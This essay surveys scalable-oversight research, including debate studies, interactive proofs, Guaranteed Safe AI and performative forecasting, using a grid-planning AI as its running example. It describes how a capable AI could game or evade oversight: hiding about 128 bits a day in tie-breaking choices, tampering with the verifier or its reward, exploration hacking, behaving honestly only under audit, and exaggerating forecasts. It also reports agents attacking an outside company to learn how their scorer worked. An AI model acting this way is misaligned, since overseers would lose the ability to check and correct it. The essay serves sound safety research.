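Some of this improvement would come from any adviser who had read the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues separated this effect from that of debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using people as both debaters and judges. Judges who heard a debate were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for those who heard a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

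In all these experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, whereas a verifier in complexity theory usually has the same input as the prover and lacks only the power to work out the answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker language models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who was assigned a side at random. Debate also made them more accurate than answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, as in the mathematics and coding questions, the results were mixed, and debate was sometimes no better than the judge answering alone.

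*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, studied judges with strong prior opinions about COVID-19. People judged factual claims about the disease about ten percentage points more accurately with AI debate than with a single AI adviser. The improvement was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics.

The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters may matter even more. Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated its effect in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) by having language models of different strengths play several oversight games. They rated the models on a scale like the one for chess players, where the stronger of two players 400 points apart is expected to score about 91%. With an overseer 400 points weaker than the model it oversees, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of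 the time in debate and 10.0% in a game about finding back doors in code. These estimates include help from models of intermediate strength, and they fall further as the gap grows.

These tests can't directly show how debate would work with provers far more capable than any person. Researchers need to know the right answer to score the judge, so they choose questions that people can settle with enough time or with access to the hidden text. A debater that could mislead every available expert would also mislead the people who write the answer key, unless a fixed verifier could check the answer.

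## Where do the assumptions fail for a far more capable AI system?

A fixed verifier can check some parts of a plan for a national power grid but not others. Suppose a grid operator asks an AI system far more capable than its engineers to decide how much each power station should produce tomorrow. Britain's operator, NESO, is already bringing AI into this work. NESO's *Volta programme* describes a project with Alphabet, Google's parent company, to improve the instructions that its control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries.

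### What a protocol could certify

For example, demand might be 100 megawatts for one hour. Station A can supply up to 60 megawatts at £40 per megawatt-hour, and stations B and C can each supply up to 80 at £70. The AI proposes 60 from A and 40 from B, which costs £5,200. The operator can check the arithmetic and the limits, and a short proof shows that no plan is cheaper. Buying everything from B and C would cost £7,000. Each megawatt-hour from A saves £30, and A can supply only 60, so no plan can save more than £1,800 or cost less than £5,200.

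A real plan covers many stations and lines, and some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to start up a gas turbine, so there may be no short proof that a plan is the cheapest. The operator can still check what the plan costs and whether it stays within the limits. If the AI simulates the plan under thousands of weather forecasts, a GKR proof can show that it ran the simulation correctly.

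None of these checks shows that the limits were right or that the plan is safe to carry out. For that, the operator has to rely on assumptions that the protocols depend on but cannot test.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

Suppose a hospital's backup generator is under repair and the operator's list of limits doesn't mention the repair. The AI's plan saves £500 by switching off one of the two power lines that supply the hospital. The plan meets every stated limit, so the verifier accepts it. If the other line fails, the hospital loses power.

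Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that such gaps are largely unavoidable. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can foresee all the circumstances, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. The same goes for a *reward function*, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour.

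When people hire a person, other institutions fill many of the gaps in the contract. Someone paid only to move boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way. She knows that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it, and she would probably feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

Stronger incentives can do more harm when the payment rule omits something important. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a 1991 argument by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because test scores don't measure creative problem-solving. Similarly, a planner that earns more for every pound it saves has a reason to use up any safety margin that the payment rule leaves out. A large reward gap makes the answer to the stated question more reliable, but it also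 increases the harm if that question is the wrong one.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the best case for relying on a written specification anyway. They want each AI system to have a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that it meets a safety specification. The guarantee is relative to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The model may be wrong, but they point out that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

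They also show how to allow for errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for *n* steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε = 0.1%, this bound is about 95% for a day of 48 half-hour steps, but almost zero for a year. The operator would do better to verify one day's plan at a time and correct the model in between.

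Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model does not solve this problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

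*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model of the grid might predict only that demand will stay between 30,000 and 38,000 megawatts, and the verifier would then require a plan that works for every value in that range. Sensors could compare the real grid with the model, and a simpler, more cautious controller could take over if the two diverged.

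This is a good answer when the operator knows what to measure, but it doesn't help the hospital, because no range of demand values accounts for a generator failure that nobody thought to include.

The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* from ARIA, the British research agency that funds Dalrymple's work in this area, also lists grid balancing among the tasks that demand quantitative assurances of safety. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* describes a power-system project within the programme. In late 2025, ARIA decided to expand its toolkit instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use it, because general AI models had improved so quickly, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports a later shift in applications towards cybersecurity, where much of what a world model has to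 describe is software.

### One correct plan among many

Soundness stops the AI from passing off a false claim, but it doesn't restrict which true claim the AI makes. In the example, stations B and C charge the same price, so they can share the last 40 megawatts in any proportion. In whole megawatts, that gives 41 plans that all cost £5,200 and pass the checks. The AI could always favour the station whose owner it wants to help.

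The AI system could also use the choice to send a message. One choice among 41 carries a little over five bits, so 24 hours of such choices carry about 128 bits, enough to send 16 characters to any program that reads the schedule. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists a similar worry, that a very intelligent system could hide dangerous effects in answers that pass verification.

A tie-breaking rule, such as using B before C, removes this freedom. But the operator must be able to confirm that the AI followed the rule, and for a large grid there may be no short proof even that a plan is the cheapest.

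The AI can also affect people and machines in ways that the protocol doesn't cover. It may attach an explanation so convincing that the engineers stop questioning the limits. While it works on the plan, it may run programs or use a network connection. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could restrict these channels for a model that does AI research. One copy of the model only answers questions, so it can influence the world only by persuading people. Another copy runs experiments in an offline data centre, which the developers reset after each task.

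Isolation suits research better than grid operation, because people can study a research result before using it, but the grid operator has to carry out the plan the next day.

### Filters weaker than the model

The operator might add a filter, a smaller program that screens the AI's inputs and outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

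The result for outputs is stronger. If a filter cannot consult whatever determines the harm, a model can produce harmful outputs that the filter cannot distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. A grid plan can present this problem if the only sure way to learn its effects is to carry it out.

Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions, and they show only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct for the first result may be contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They conclude that safety can't come from outside filters alone and requires access to the model's internals.

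The theorems are consistent with the results about weak verifiers, because a verifier can demand a proof and reject any plan without one, while a filter has to judge each output without a proof. But the prover can prove only what the verifier can define, and the operator has no definition of a harmless plan.

### The verifier's own power supply

The definition of an interactive proof allows the prover unlimited computing power but no access to the verifier's computer. An AI that plans the power grid might control that computer's electricity supply, and it might have written some of the operator's software. A prover that can predict the verifier's coin flips can make sum-check accept a false count, and one that can edit the verdict can get any claim accepted without a valid proof.

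Payments are just as vulnerable to tampering. In the rational proof for a formula with seven solutions, an honest prover earned $1.78 on average. A prover that could alter the payment record would get the full $2 every time. The reward gap measures how payments differ between reports under one fixed rule, so it doesn't include the profit from changing the rule.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI might maximise a reward based on human feedback by taking control of the reward mechanism instead of doing what people want. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discussed systems that rewrite their reward functions, but considered the subject speculative. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had attacked an outside company mainly, it seemed, to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

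The verifier can be very small. A program that checks a finished schedule, for example, needs no AI or internet connection. The operator could have two teams write it separately and run it on an isolated machine with its own battery and source of random numbers. This setup would be much easier to defend than an ordinary office network. Cryptographic signatures can protect the messages between the verifier and the people who act on its verdict, unless the AI can break them. Those people are harder to protect, because they have to talk to the AI to do their jobs.

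### A reward is not a salary

A contract offers money to someone who already wants it. In training, a reward is a number the developer uses to adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The trained model does not necessarily aim for reward, and it may never receive any after training.

Two planners might report their costs accurately throughout training, even though one always does so and the other does so only when it expects an audit. If the developer audits every training run, both earn the same reward. After training, when audits become rare, only the first still reports accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues point out more generally that a system may not adopt its goals as intended, even when people have specified them correctly.

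A rational proof can also depend on a tiny reward gap, and training may never register the difference.

An AI system has one advantage over a hired expert, who arrives with their own interests. Its designer sets its goals and could in principle give it the right ones, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note. They add that a conflict of interest can still develop once training begins, because the stated reward differs from what people want.

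Buhl and colleagues offer a way to use rewards without knowing a model's goals. If the reward favours honesty, and the developer can show that the model earns nearly as much reward as it could, then the model must be honest most of the time. The main obstacle is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some high-scoring strategy so that training never reinforces it. One idea is to have a trusted model attempt a task many times and measure the reward for its best attempt. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

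They also continue training after deployment and restrict the model to *low-stakes* settings. The largest possible loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions between rounds of training, must be small compared with the total at stake. If a planner issues an instruction every half hour, each risking at most £10,000, and is trained daily, it could lose at most £480,000 before the developer corrects it. An AI that advises on which battery to charge might meet this condition, but one that controls the whole grid does not, because a single bad plan could black out the country.

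### A forecast that changes the outcome

The operator also wants to know how likely a shortage is. Suppose that it publishes the AI's forecast. If a shortage seems likely, households rush to charge their cars and batteries, which makes one more likely. Say that when the AI reports a probability *r*, the true probability becomes

*t* = 0.3 + 0.5*r*.

The honest forecast is 60%, because making it causes the true probability to be 60%. A forecast that influences its own outcome is a *performative prediction*. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a *fixed point* when it matches the probability it produces.

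Under Brier's rule, with a top payment of $2, the AI expects

2 − 2*t*(1 − *t*) − 2(*r* − *t*)².

When the prover was counting a formula's solutions, it couldn't change *t*, so it could only lose money by moving *r* away from *t*. Here it can change both. Substituting for *t*, the squared terms cancel and leave 1.40 + 0.20*r*, so the AI always gains by reporting a higher number:

| Reported chance of a shortage | True chance after the report | Average payment |
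|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | $1.40 |
| 60% | 60% | $1.52 |
| 80% | 70% | $1.56 |
| 100% | 80% | $1.60 |

The AI loses 8 cents for inaccuracy by reporting 100% instead of 60%, but gains 16 cents because the outcome has become easier to predict. The payment rewards it for exaggerating and for making a shortage more likely.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

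Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some situations where the forecast influences the outcome. For yes-or-no events, the operator can choose a rule that makes the most profitable report as close to accurate as it likes, if it knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the penalty for the same error must then be enormously larger at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can achieve this accuracy in general. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation of yes-or-no forecasts in a model with audits.

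The developer can also change the training. Suppose the AI first reports 100%, and shortages follow 80% of the time. The developer treats that 80% as fixed and trains the AI to report it. The true chance of a shortage then falls to 70%, so the next target is 70%, then 65%, and the forecasts settle at 60%. Each step rewards the AI for matching the outcome, not for changing it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that a model might learn to steer outcomes anyway, for example if it searches for the forecast with the highest expected score.

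The operator could instead ask the AI what would happen under each possible plan. This creates a new incentive to misreport, which Hudson illustrates with an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose that plan X has a 50% chance of avoiding a shortage and plan Y only 25%. Under Brier's rule, an honest forecast earns $1.50 on average if the operator chooses X and $1.625 if it chooses Y, because the result of Y is easier to predict. The AI therefore reports a 20% chance for X, and the operator picks Y, the worse plan.

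Hudson proposes using two forecasters and rewarding each by the difference between its own score and the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the operator towards Y, because doing so raises both scores equally. The operator acts on the more favourable forecast for each plan, so if one forecaster gives plan X a falsely low forecast, the other can gain by giving an accurate one. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the operator chooses the best plan. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their rewards, and Hudson has tested the method only in a toy environment.

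The table compares each assumption with its counterpart when the operator hires a human engineer.

| Assumption | With a human expert | How it can fail for a far more capable AI | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification matches the wish | Law, custom and conscience fill many gaps in the contract | The AI follows the stated limits and ignores what nobody wrote down | Cautious world models, short plans and monitoring |
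| The prover acts only through its messages | The expert may persuade people or favour friends, but colleagues may notice | The AI picks the correct answer that suits it, persuades its readers or gets harmful content past a filter | Fixed formats, tie-breaking rules and isolation |
| The verifier, its coins and the payment are out of reach | Separate auditors and criminal law discourage tampering | The AI alters software, predicts the coins or takes over the reward | A small, isolated verifier with its own coins and power supply |
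| The prover maximises this payment and nothing else | The expert has other motives too, but wants to be paid | Training produces a model that pursues something else | Evidence that the model isn't passing up reward, continued training and low-stakes tasks |
| The answer doesn't change what it describes | A trusted forecaster can also move events | The AI predicts the effects of its own forecast and profits from them | Training that treats outcomes as given, or two forecasters paid by the difference in their scores |
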